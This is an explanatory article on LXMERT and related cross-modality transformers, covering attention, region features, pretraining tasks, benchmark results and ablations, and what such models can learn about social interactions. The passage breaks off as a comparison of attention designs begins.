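# LXMERT and cross-modality transformers: how they join vision and language, and how far that reaches into social understanding

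## What the models take in, and what counts as social understanding

LXMERT is a neural network that takes in a picture and a sentence together and can, for example, answer a written question about the picture. Tan and Bansal (2019) presented it as one of the first models to extend large-scale pretraining from language alone to vision and language together. The name stands for "Learning Cross-Modality Encoder Representations from Transformers". A modality is a kind of input, such as text, images, video or sound. A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and a cross-modality transformer uses information from one modality when it processes another.

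LXMERT learned from everyday photographs paired with captions and questions. Many of the photographs show people, which raises the question of whether a model that can match "a man hands a woman a cup" to the right picture has learned anything about the man and the woman beyond what they look like. The same question applies to multimodal language models, the usual design since about 2023. These are large language models that also take in images, video or sound, and developers want to use them in robots, cars and content moderation, where mistakes about people matter. Researchers have run few social tests on LXMERT, so most of the evidence comes from its relatives and successors. How well that evidence applies to LXMERT depends on what the models have in common.

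### Embeddings and attention

A neural network computes with numbers, so a word or a piece of a picture must first become a list of numbers, called its embedding. LXMERT's embeddings have 768 numbers each. Training adjusts these numbers, and words with similar uses tend to end up with similar embeddings.

The operation that lets one embedding influence another is attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first transformer around it, for machine translation. The network multiplies each embedding by three learned matrices to make three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the keys like the labels in an index, and the values like the entries behind the labels. To update one item, the network takes the dot product of its query with every key (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results),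 which gives a high score where the two match. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For many items at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where d_k is the length of a key. Vaswani and colleagues added the division by its square root because long vectors produce large dot products, which push the softmax towards all-or-nothing weights and slow down learning.

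Suppose the word "cup" attends to three regions of a picture, showing a cup, a hand and a window, with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for "cup" is the sum of the three regions' values, each multiplied by its weight, so it draws mostly on the cup region. A real model runs several of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that one can track grammar, for example, while another tracks location. It also adds position information to the embeddings, because attention alone ignores order and would treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same set of words.

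In the example, the query came from a word, and the keys and values came from image regions. This is cross-attention, in which items of one modality draw information from items of another. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence, so words draw on other words, or regions on other regions. LXMERT uses both, and runs its cross-attention from text to image and from image to text, an arrangement known as co-attention. The formula is the same throughout, and nothing in it is specific to people or objects. Training determines whether the word "angry" draws on a face, a raised fist, or only the word "shouting" next to it.

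### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Tan and Bansal adapted their training method from BERT, a Google language model. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages of training, starting with pretraining on 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, without human labels. The researchers picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the context on both sides. The model also learned to predict whether the second sentence in a pair had followed the first in the source text.

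In the second stage, fine-tuning, Devlin and colleagues added a small output layer to the pretrained model and kept training all of its parameters on labelled examples of one task, such as question answering. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning the pretrained model for any result in their paper takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised chip. The method set new records on eleven language tasks and made "pretrain, then fine-tune" the standard approach.

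The main alternative to co-attention, called merged attention, also comes from BERT. BERT packs two sentences into one sequence, and Devlin and colleagues point out that self-attention over that sequence effectively includes cross-attention in both directions. Merged attention replaces the second sentence with image regions and uses one attention operation over the combined list of words and regions.

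LXMERT's version of the hidden-word task also supplies a picture. If the missing word is "carrot", the sentence may fit many vegetables, and the picture shows which one it is. This is how pretraining is supposed to connect words to things seen, and it works best when the sentence alone doesn't reveal the word. If the verb is hidden in "a woman comforts a crying child", the rest of the sentence is nearly enough to identify it, so the model can do well on the caption without using the woman's posture or the child's face. It is also hard to credit pretraining with a social skill after fine-tuning, because the model has by then been trained on labelled examples of the task used to test it. To find out what pretraining contributed, researchers have to compare the model with the same model fine-tuned without pretraining.

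### From a picture to a list of regions

Sentences are already divided into words, but models of LXMERT's generation used an object detector to divide pictures into regions. Most of them relied on the detector that Ren, He and colleagues (2015) designed in *Faster R-CNN*. An image network first computes a grid of features from the picture. A small network then slides over the grid and considers nine template boxes at each position, in three sizes and three shapes. It scores each box for the presence of any kind of object and shifts the edges to fit. A typical grid has about 2,400 positions, which gives over 20,000 candidate boxes. The detector discards those that overlap too much with a better-scoring box, and a second stage classifies the remaining boxes and adjusts them again.

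Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, used this detector to produce input for language tasks. They kept the boxes with a reasonably high confidence score for some object, up to 100 per picture, and averaged the features inside each box into a list of 2,048 numbers. They discarded the detector's labels, such as "man" or "red car", so the later model gets only the numbers. They found that 36 regions per picture worked almost as well as the larger set, and LXMERT uses 36.

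The information in those numbers depends on what the detector learned to distinguish. Anderson and colleagues trained it on *Visual Genome* (2016), a collection of photographs in which human annotators had marked objects, attributes such as "yellow" or "standing", and about 18 relationships per picture, such as a man "jumping over" a fire hydrant. The detector's training used 1,600 object classes and 400 attribute classes, but left out the relationships. Training therefore encouraged the detector to encode that a region shows a man and that he is standing, but did not directly encourage it to encode what he is doing to the person beside him.

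Human vision seems to work differently. *Incidental visual processing of spatiotemporal cues in communicative interactions*, a brain-imaging study, reports an emerging consensus that people process interacting figures more as a unified whole than one by one. A region-based model could still capture interactions, because boxes overlap, some enclose several related objects, and the attention layers combine them. But the later layers have to assemble the interaction from parts, and they cannot recover a detail, such as the direction of a glance, that was lost in the averaging. This limitation applies to one generation of models. Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIAL CAPTION*, describe current multimodal language models as typically joining a language model to a general vision encoder through an alignment module, with no list of detected objects in between.

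### Three abilities under one name

Mathur and colleagues define social understanding as interpreting interactions by inferring information that is often unstated, such as people's intents, their behaviour and the dynamics between them. Researchers divide this broad ability in different ways. *Towards Social AI*, a survey by Lee, Li and colleagues (2024), distinguishes between understanding cues from several modalities, dynamics among several people, and beliefs. When judging test results, it helps to separate what a system sees, what it infers about people's minds, and what it predicts they will do.

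**Social perception** is perceiving from bodies, faces, gaze and voices who is interacting with whom, and how. Psychologists long studied it one person at a time. According to *Why are social interactions found quickly in visual search tasks?*, research on how people perceive interactions dates only from the last few years. One early result is that when two people appear to be interacting, the emotion on one face changes how observers see the expression on the other.

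A care robot needs this ability in order to tell whether someone is speaking to it. Designers of conversational systems have mostly assumed a single user. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (2024) reports hospital trials in which elderly patients usually arrived with a companion, and a system designed for two-way conversation performed poorly. If a patient turns to her daughter and asks "Is it left here?", the robot has to notice that she turned her head. Even that cue can mislead, because people sometimes face a machine while talking to each other. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), a study of agents in virtual environments, therefore includes speaking turns in which the speaker does not face the intended addressee.

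**Mental-state inference**, which psychologists also call theory of mind, is working out what a person believes, wants, feels or intends. A content moderator uses it on memes. "Great turnout today" is praise under a photograph of a packed hall and mockery under a photograph of an empty one. The moderator must recognise the hall and read the words, but the decision depends on what the person who combined them meant and who the target was. A system could learn to sort many memes correctly from recurring combinations of words and pictures without inferring anyone's intention, so a correct label alone does not show whether it made that inference.

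**Predicting or explaining what people do** uses perception and inference. In Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions*, Leyla Isik, a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University, says a self-driving car should be able to tell whether two people are having a conversation or are about to cross the street. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* describes a harder case from real traffic. Two women approach an intersection as if to cross and step into the road, then stop, look around and point. A human driver sees that they are working out where to go and drives on. A system that tracked them as two separate pedestrians could reasonably predict that both would cross. To predict correctly that they will stay put for now, it has to recognize that they are together and infer that they are undecided.

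Outside circumstances can also make people's actions differ from their intentions. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) separates the intention to cross, an internal decision, from the forecast that someone will be on the road. For example, a man may firmly intend to cross but be held back by a lorry.

Language models give a further reason to score inference and prediction separately, since a single average over both can hide a large gap between them. Suppose a shopper carries a sealed carton of spoiled milk to the till. We can ask whether she knows that the milk is bad, and whether she will pay for it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three language models on written stories with such paired questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, identified the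 mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so the model's errors were systematic. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%, which suggests that part of the trouble lay in applying what it had already identified. The gap was much smaller on another set of stories, so its size depends on the test.

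### When the words alone give the answer

The wording of a question about a picture may give away the answer. The standard check is a text-only baseline, in which researchers withhold the image or video and score the model on the question alone. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test about videos, well above the 25% expected from guessing. If the text-only baseline is 60%, the text leaves 40 of every hundred questions unsolved, and adding the video brings a net gain of only 10.

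The problem became prominent with VQA, a large collection of questions about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. This was partly because the people writing the questions could see the pictures and rarely asked about things that weren't in them. To correct this, Goyal and colleagues found a second, similar picture with a different answer for as many questions as they could. Models trained on the old collection scored about six or seven points lower on the new one. Tan and Bansal tested LXMERT on this second version, among other tests.

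Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trace such shortcuts to general knowledge and to patterns in the test itself. A model can use general knowledge to estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing it. On MMMU, a test of expert knowledge with images, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with the images removed. Patterns also appear in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, where more than half the counting questions have the answer "2". When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it.

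That last result matters for models like LXMERT, which are fine-tuned before every test. An untrained text-only model can score low on a test that is still full of patterns that a model will learn during fine-tuning. The fair comparison is with a text-only model trained on the same labelled examples.

Current tests still have this weakness. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, audited 23,250 questions from 18 widely used collections and removed 40.7% of them because five text-only models could answer them too often. They then removed questions that were too easy or faulty. The ranking of 27 models barely changed, but their average score fell by about a fifth. A test with this weakness may therefore still show which model is better, even though its scores exaggerate how well the models interpret images.

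Baselines without visual input can be low. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra its 522 tasks with the media removed. The model passed 4 of them on all three attempts and 67 at least once, mostly by luck on two-way questions. One such question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, and the model, with no picture, replied that the director was too far away.

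Like wording, a very common answer can make a score look better than it is. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* reports that GPT-4o identified the addressee in recorded three-person conversations 80.9% of the time, but always naming the most common answer would have scored 80.6%.

A high text-only baseline on social questions can still reflect some inference about mental states, because words are often good evidence about minds. If a transcript contains "I can't believe you told her", a model that infers a feeling of betrayal from the line has done something relevant to mental-state inference, but this is no evidence that it can read a face. On a test such as Social-IQ, which asks about videos of people interacting, a high baseline therefore mainly weakens claims of social perception. Claims about mental-state inference need a separate check of whether the answer followed from what the people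 said and did or from how the options were worded.

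## LXMERT: its layers, training and results

LXMERT first processes the sentence and the picture separately, then exchanges information between the words and the image regions. Tan and Bansal built it from three stacks of transformer layers: a language encoder for the words, an "object-relationship" encoder for the regions, and a cross-modality encoder that joins them. All the layers use the attention operation that Vaswani and colleagues introduced. The main novelties are how the picture is fed into the model and the five tasks used to train it.

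### Embedding the words and the regions

LXMERT splits a sentence into word pieces with BERT's tokenizer, which can turn "eating" into "eat" and "-ing". Each piece and each position in the sentence has a learned embedding of 768 numbers. The model adds each piece's embedding to that of its position, then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the resulting numbers to a standard average and spread. It also puts a special marker, which stands for no word, at the start of the sentence. The marker's embedding later serves as a summary of the whole input.

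For the picture, the detector that Anderson and colleagues trained supplies 36 regions. Each region j comes with a list of 2,048 features, f_j, and the coordinates of its box, p_j. LXMERT converts both to 768 numbers with learned weights W and b, normalises them, and takes the average:

$$\hat f_j=\text{LayerNorm}(W_F f_j+b_F),\qquad \hat p_j=\text{LayerNorm}(W_P p_j+b_P),\qquad v_j=\frac{\hat f_j+\hat p_j}{2}$$

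Normalising the features and coordinates before averaging them keeps either from dominating the result. Anderson and colleagues' question-answering model used the features without the coordinates. LXMERT needs the coordinates because attention ignores order, so without them the model would have little information about which cup is "the cup on the left". During pretraining, when the model has to predict the contents of hidden regions, the coordinates also show which part of the picture is missing. But they only describe positions in a flat image, so the boxes of two people can overlap even if one is standing ten metres behind the other.

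There was some evidence that detected regions suit this kind of task better than an even grid of squares. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) measured how much of a model's attention fell on the parts of the picture that a question was about. The share was about 80% for two models that used detector features and 43% after a switch to grid features.

### Nineteen layers in three stacks

The language encoder has nine layers, and the other two encoders have five each. Tan and Bansal gave language more layers because the region features already come from the detector's 101-layer network. Counting each single-modality layer as half a cross-modality layer gives a total of (9 + 5)/2 + 5 = 12, the same depth as the standard BERT model.

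Each layer in the language and object-relationship encoders applies self-attention, then passes each embedding separately through a small two-layer feed-forward network. After each of these steps, the model adds the step's input to its output and normalises the result. Adding the input makes it easier for a layer to adjust an embedding without replacing it.

A cross-modality layer begins with the exchange between text and image. Write $T^{k}$ for the list of all word embeddings after layer k, and $R^{k}$ for the list of all region embeddings. The cross-attention step turns the previous layer's lists into two new ones, $A^{k}$ for the words and $B^{k}$ for the regions:

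$$A^{k}=\text{Cross}\left(T^{k-1};\,R^{k-1}\right)$$

$$B^{k}=\text{Cross}\left(R^{k-1};\,T^{k-1}\right)$$

The list before the semicolon provides the queries, and the list after it provides the keys and values. Both lines use the outputs of the previous layer, so the words and the regions update at the same time. Self-attention and a feed-forward step follow within each modality:

$$T^{k}=\text{FF}\left(\text{Self}\left(A^{k}\right)\right)$$

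$$R^{k}=\text{FF}\left(\text{Self}\left(B^{k}\right)\right)$$

(The paper's notation appears to feed the cross-attention output directly into the feed-forward step, but this is probably an error, because the paper's text describes the three steps in the order given here.) The self-attention step spreads the information gained through cross-attention. If the embedding for "woman" has taken in information from the image region showing a particular woman, the embedding for "holding" can get that information from "woman" rather than from the image. Because the model has five such layers, it can repeat the exchange with embeddings that already mix the two modalities.

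### One cross-attention step with numbers

In a talk about the model, Tan and Bansal illustrate the training with the question "Who is eating the carrot?". The picture might show a rabbit eating a carrot while a dog watches, and the model has to predict the question's hidden last word. Before reaching the first cross-modality layer, the hidden word passes through nine language layers, where it takes in information from "eating". Its query can therefore match regions that show food.

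Suppose the carrot region gets a scaled score of 2, the rabbit 1 and the dog 0, the same scores as the cup, the hand and the window in the earlier example. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Real values are long lists, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Let one number stand for "food" and the other for "animal", and let the values be (3, 0) for the carrot, (0, 3) for the rabbit and (0, 2) for the dog. The output is

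$$0.67\,(3,0)+0.24\,(0,3)+0.09\,(0,2)\approx(2.0,\;0.9)$$

The model then adds the hidden word's own embedding. If that was (0.5, 0.5), the result before normalisation is (2.5, 1.4), which leans towards food. After the remaining layers, an output layer turns the embedding into a probability for every word piece in the vocabulary. If "carrot" gets a low probability, training adjusts all the matrices used, including those that produced the scores, so that a similar query will match a similar region better next time. This process doesn't need labels showing which region goes with which word.

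In the same layer, the carrot region also attends to the words and can draw on "eating". To answer the question, not just complete it, the model has to connect the carrot with the rabbit, and their overlapping boxes are a useful clue. It can ignore the dog and the fact that the dog is watching.

LXMERT's last layer outputs an embedding for each word, an embedding for each region of the picture, and an embedding for the marker at the start of the sentence. Tasks that need a single judgement about the picture and the sentence together use this third embedding, which Tan and Bansal call the cross-modality output.

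### Five pretraining tasks

**Hidden words.** This is BERT's task with a picture added, and each word again had a 15% chance of being picked. The task encourages the model to connect words with image regions when the rest of the sentence doesn't determine the hidden word, as with "carrot".

**Hidden region features.** The researchers also hid each region with a probability of 15% by setting its features to zero, and the model had to reconstruct the original 2,048 numbers. The penalty grows with the square of the error. The model can use the sentence or the neighbouring regions. For example, a plate often lies between a knife and a fork. Learning what things look like and what usually appears next to them helps the model do this task.

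**Hidden region labels.** For the same hidden regions, the model had to name the object's class. Human annotators had labelled most of the pictures, but the collections used different lists of classes, so Tan and Bansal used the detector's labels as the right answers. LXMERT therefore also learned from the detector's mistakes. Anderson and colleagues had kept "person", "man" and "guy" as separate classes, so a guess of "guy" counted as wrong if the detector's label was "man".

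In the matching task, the model had to decide whether a picture and a sentence belonged together. Half the time, the researchers replaced the sentence with one from another picture. The task requires information from both modalities, but often very little of it. If the sentence mentions a giraffe and the picture shows a kitchen, the word "giraffe" is enough to show that they don't match. *Visual Genome* uses "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" to show why relationships matter, but a sentence taken at random from another picture will hardly ever differ from the right one only in how the same things are related.

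About a third of LXMERT's training sentences were questions about pictures, and the model had to choose each answer from a list of 9,500 that covered roughly 90% of the questions. The task applied only when the question belonged to the picture. Tan and Bansal added it for the last ten of the twenty passes through the data because it needed less training than the other tasks.

The model's total error was the unweighted sum of its errors on all the tasks. The detector stayed fixed during pretraining, which took ten days on four Titan Xp graphics cards.

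The training data came from five collections. One was *Microsoft COCO Captions*, for which Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to write five captions for each everyday photograph taken from Flickr. The largest share of the data came from Visual Genome's short descriptions of picture regions.

| Collection | Picture-sentence pairs | Kind of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome descriptions | 5.39 million | Phrases about one part of a picture |
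| Visual Genome questions | 1.44 million | Written by people |
| GQA questions | 1.07 million | Generated by a program |
| VQA questions | 658,000 | Written by people |
| COCO captions | 617,000 | Full sentences about a whole picture |

LXMERT's training datasets together contain 9.18 million image-sentence pairs but only 180,000 different images, or about 51 sentences per image. The text totals around 100 million words, compared with the 3.3 billion used to train BERT.

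### What the three tests require

Tan and Bansal fine-tuned the pretrained model separately for each of three tests, with four passes through the training examples.

**VQA** contains 1.1 million questions that people wrote about photographs, such as "What is the man holding?". LXMERT uses the balanced version from Goyal and colleagues, who tried to find a second picture for each question. They showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked for one in which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The workers found none for 22% of the questions. For example, they couldn't find a picture in which a banana wasn't yellow, so some answer patterns from the unbalanced version remain. The scoring compares the model's answer with those of ten people, which allows for some disagreement.

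**GQA** tests multi-step reasoning about a single picture. Hudson and Manning started from scene graphs, annotations that list the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relationships between them. A program then turned paths through a graph into questions. To answer "What color is the apple on the white table?", a system has to find a table, check that it is white, find the apple on it and report the apple's colour. The program also made questions with plausible false details, such as whether a girl is eating ice cream when she is eating cake. It produced 22 million questions, which the researchers cut to 1.7 million to balance the distribution of answers. About 52% of GQA's questions combine several steps, compared with 3% of VQA's.

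In **NLVR2**, a system judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, showed workers four pairs of similar photographs and asked for a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the others. One sentence is "No more than two cheetahs are present." Another is true only if the left picture has twice as many dogs as the right one and at least two dogs are standing. Because the same sentence appears with both answers, its wording alone is almost no help in predicting the answer. The collection has 107,292 examples, and none of its sentences or photographs were part of LXMERT's pretraining. This makes it a better test of transfer than VQA or GQA, whose training questions were used in that pretraining.

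LXMERT takes one picture at a time, so for NLVR2 it processes the sentence with each photograph separately, and a small classifier then combines the two cross-modality outputs. The regions of one photograph never attend to those of the other. To judge whether the left photograph shows twice as many dogs as the right, the model has to encode something like a count in each output, and the classifier has to compare them.

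### The scores, then and now

The scores below are percentages of correct answers on the test sets. The earlier best scores are the ones Tan and Bansal listed when they submitted their paper in May 2019.

| Test | Wording only | Earlier best | LXMERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 44.3 | 70.4 | 72.5 | not reported |
| GQA | 41.1 | 57.1 | 60.3 | 89.3 |
| NLVR2 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 76.2 | 96.1 |

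LXMERT set a new record on each test. It gained two or three points over strong earlier systems on VQA and GQA, and almost 23 points on NLVR2, where no earlier system had done much better than guessing. Suhr and colleagues had tested several visual reasoning networks on NLVR2, and most fit the training examples but failed on new ones.

The wording-only scores come from text-only baselines, which answered without the picture. On VQA's yes-or-no questions, the baseline scored 66.8% and LXMERT scored 88.2%. On questions whose answers were neither yes-or-no nor numbers, the scores were 27.6% and 63.1%, so the picture made a much larger difference there. The baselines used older and simpler text networks than LXMERT. A stronger text model trained on the same questions might score higher on VQA and GQA, which would shrink the part of LXMERT's score that must have come from the picture. This is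 a minor concern for NLVR2, because the text baseline did no better than answering "true" every time.

On GQA's open questions, LXMERT scored 45.0% and people scored 87.4%. The human score comes from a majority vote among five people, so it may overstate how well one person would do, but the gap is too wide for the voting to explain much of it.

Suhr and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of NLVR2 sentences for which a model judges every pair of photographs correctly. LXMERT reached 42.1%, against 12.0% for the earlier best system. Each sentence in the test comes with about three and a half pairs on average, so a model that was right 76% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all the pairs right for roughly 40% of the sentences. LXMERT did only slightly better, so its correct answers were apparently not concentrated on sentences it could handle reliably.

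All of these scores are now out of date. By the time Tan and Bansal presented the paper in November 2019, ViLBERT, VisualBERT and UNITER had already appeared with related designs, and UNITER was within a tenth of a point of LXMERT on VQA. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, ranks LXMERT 664th on VQA and 963rd on GQA in its undated entry for the paper. The exact ranks depend on which results the site includes, but it lists hundreds of better ones. The tests are still useful here because they come with controlled comparisons that show what the pretraining did.

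### Which parts of the training mattered

Tan and Bansal retrained the model with parts missing, a procedure called ablation. The scores below come from smaller development sets, so the full model's figures differ slightly from its test results.

| Version | VQA | GQA | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining from random weights | 69.9 | 60.0 | 74.9 |
| Full pretraining from BERT's weights | 68.8 | 58.3 | 70.1 |
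| Pretraining without the question task | 68.9 | 58.2 | 72.4 |
| Pretraining without the two region tasks | 66.3 | 57.1 | 50.9 |
| No pretraining, BERT's weights | 65.5 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| No pretraining, random weights | 65.1 | 50.0 | 50.9 |

Without pretraining, the network scores 50.9% on NLVR2, even though it has the same cross-attention layers and gets the same fine-tuning. Answering "true" to everything also scores 50.9%, so fine-tuning alone taught the network nothing useful for this test. Skipping pretraining lowered its VQA score far less, perhaps because VQA has over 400,000 training questions and NLVR2 only 86,000 examples. Cross-attention lets the network combine words with information from image regions, but in this case it needed to train on millions of other examples before it could use that information.

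The researchers also added cross-modality layers to BERT one at a time, without joint pretraining. VQA accuracy rose from 62.8% with an older attention method to 66.5% with five of the new layers, and full pretraining raised it to 69.9%, so the design and the pretraining contributed about equally on VQA. NLVR2 accuracy stayed at about 51% no matter how many layers they added.

More surprisingly, the version without the region tasks also scored 50.9% on NLVR2, even though it still learned to predict hidden words, match sentences to pictures and answer questions. Adding back either region task brought the score above 72%. Perhaps the model could do well enough on the language tasks by relying heavily on the wording, while the region tasks forced it to build usable embeddings of what was in the picture. If so, the most important things LXMERT learned in pretraining were what objects look like,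 what the detector calls them and where they tend to occur.

NLVR2 is poorly suited to comparing the weaker versions, however, because its scores in these experiments are all either close to 51% or above 70%, as if the model either passes a threshold or doesn't. On VQA and GQA, dropping the region tasks lowered the scores by 3.6 and 2.9 points. The paper gives one score for each version and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of half a point mean little.

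Starting from BERT's weights helped when there was no joint pretraining, especially on GQA, where it added six points. With joint pretraining it hurt, by 4.8 points on NLVR2. Tan and Bansal suggest that BERT can already predict many hidden words from the sentence alone, so the model has less need to use the picture. Consistent with this, the version that started from BERT had lower errors for the first three passes through the data, and then the version that started from random weights caught up. But BERT has twelve layers and LXMERT's language encoder has nine, so the researchers could copy only part of BERT, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a truncated BERT is simply a poor starting point.

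Tan and Bansal also looked at the model's attention weights. For the question "Is it warm enough for him to be wearing shorts?", the strongest links between text and picture involved nouns and pronouns. They also drew lines between the picture regions with the strongest attention in the first object-relationship layer, which gave a plausible map of how the objects in one picture were related. These are a few chosen examples, and a strong attention weight doesn't prove that the model's answer depended on it. The ablations are better evidence because they show how the scores changed when something was removed.

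### What this training could teach about people

LXMERT learned about people only from still photographs and short English sentences. Its best version started from random weights rather than BERT's, so the only text it was trained on was captions and questions. BERT's training text also included books, in which characters have motives, keep secrets and make mistakes. Multimodal language models don't have this limitation, because they build on a language model trained on far more text.

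The captions mostly describe what anyone can see. Chen and colleagues told the caption writers not to describe what might have happened before or might happen later, or what a person might say. These rules suit a collection of picture descriptions, but they exclude much of what people would normally say to explain someone's behaviour. The writers didn't follow them strictly. In one sample caption, a batter "readies to swing at the pitch" while the umpire "looks on", which describes an intention and a gaze. A model could learn to predict "readies" from the batter's stance, which would link a posture with what is about to happen, but it could also learn to predict the word from the bat and the baseball field.

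Visual Genome's descriptions are shorter but include many actions, such as "girl feeding large elephant". Its annotators also wrote at least one "why" question for every picture, and VQA has some, including "Why is the person using an umbrella?". GQA has none, because Hudson and Manning concentrated on factual questions and left out those about intentions. Even the "why" questions may have taught LXMERT little, because explanations tend to be longer and more varied than colours or numbers, and many probably fell outside the list of 9,500 answers. The model could learn that people use umbrellas because of rain, but it could not compose an explanation that wasn't on the list.

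The detector sets a firmer limit. Anderson and colleagues began with 2,000 object classes and 500 attribute classes, then removed abstract ones that the detector handled badly. LXMERT's training left the detector unchanged, so captions could not improve its features, even if many of them mentioned a smile.

The training data also had no sound and no sequence of events. Tone of voice can turn a compliment into an insult, and a pause can show that someone is unsure. A photograph of the two undecided women at the intersection might show them stepping into the road, but not that they then stopped and looked around.

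These limits should affect the three social abilities differently. In social perception, LXMERT should do fairly well with interactions that captions often name and that can be recognized from objects or positions, such as feeding, hugging or playing a game. It should do worse when two scenes contain the same people and objects and differ only in who is doing what to whom. Few of its training tasks depended on that difference, and Tan and Bansal listed tasks that capture relationships between nouns and verbs as a next step.

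Mental-state inference should be weaker still. The model may connect "happy" with certain faces and settings. But caption writers described each scene as they saw it, and the captioned pictures seldom show that someone in the scene believes something different. If LXMERT or a close relative does well on questions about beliefs and intentions after fine-tuning, that success most likely comes from the wording of the questions and the labelled examples. The model should also be weak at predicting what people will do, because its training data didn't show what happened after any of the photographs.

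This forecast could be too pessimistic. Hidden-word prediction rewards the use of any cue that helps, labelled or not. If captions distinguish people who are "arguing" from people who are "talking", a model can reduce its error by using raised arms or the distance between two bodies, provided the region features preserve them. It would count against the forecast if a model of this type could tell apart scenes that differ only in who does what, if its scores on social questions fell sharply without the picture, or if its judgements tracked people's on scenes for which it had no fine-tuning.

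## A controlled comparison of ways to join image and text

LXMERT was one of several models that appeared in August and September 2019, all using BERT's layers, detected image regions, hidden words and a matching task. They joined the words and regions in different ways, and their inventors drew opposite conclusions about which way was better. The models also differed in their data and training, so the published scores could not show who was right. Two later studies retrained such models under the same conditions, and these studies are the best evidence on what cross-attention contributes.

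### Two streams or one

Lu, Batra and colleagues (2019) built ViLBERT, the model most similar to LXMERT. It also gives words and regions separate streams of layers and connects the streams through co-attention. Its text stream started from BERT's weights, and it was trained on 3.1 million web pictures paired with alt-text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. Like Tan and Bansal, Lu, Batra and colleagues gave the regions less further processing than the words. They worried that passing regions through BERT's own layers might damage what BERT had learned about language. The single-stream version they built for comparison scored 68.9% on VQA, while ViLBERT scored 70.6%.

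*VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) is that simpler design, and it uses merged attention. The model learned to predict hidden words and to recognise captions that didn't fit the picture, but not to predict hidden image regions. Combining image and text early helped. When the researchers kept the regions out until one extra layer at the end, the VQA score fell from 70.8% to 68.2%. They also found attention heads that linked verbs to the right participants, such as "walking" to the man who was walking in a street scene.

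UNITER uses merged attention too. In *UNITER*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) hid either words or image regions in each training example, never both, so that the model always had either the word "dog" or the picture of the dog to work from. An extra task trained it to bring the embeddings of words close to those of matching regions. UNITER has 86 million parameters, leaving out the word embeddings, and LXMERT has 183 million, yet UNITER scored higher on NLVR2's public test, with 77.9% to LXMERT's 74.5%. The UNITER team took this as evidence for using one stream, whereas the ViLBERT team had taken their own comparison as evidence for using two.

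### What the two arrangements compute

The designs have more in common than the terms suggest. Bugliarello and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked*, showed this by dividing the attention scores of a merged model into four blocks. With T for the words and R for the regions, the scores are

$$QK^{T}=\begin{pmatrix} S_{TT} & S_{TR}\\ S_{RT} & S_{RR}\end{pmatrix}$$

The block S_TR holds the score of every word's query against every region's key, and the other blocks follow the same pattern. Merged attention uses all four blocks in one step. A two-stream model uses S_TR and S_RT in its cross-attention step, and S_TT and S_RR in its self-attention steps. Co-attention is therefore a restricted form of merged attention. This holds exactly only if both directions use the same learned matrices, as they do in LXMERT's cross-attention.

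The restriction changes how the softmax distributes its weights. In the earlier example, the word "cup" gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to the cup, the hand and the window. Suppose a merged model gives the three regions the same scores and also gives the word "holds" a score of 2. The softmax now covers all four items, and the weights become about 0.40 for the cup, 0.15 for the hand, 0.05 for the window and 0.40 for "holds". If a merged model gives the words high enough scores, it can put very little weight on the picture. In co-attention, the weights on the regions always add up to one, even when the picture is barely relevant.

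### Five kinds of attention on the same data

Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind tested these choices most directly in *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers* (2021). Their base model resembles ViLBERT, with six language-only layers followed by six layers that include co-attention. They trained it on 2.7 million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, the web collection that ViLBERT used, and then changed one component at a time.

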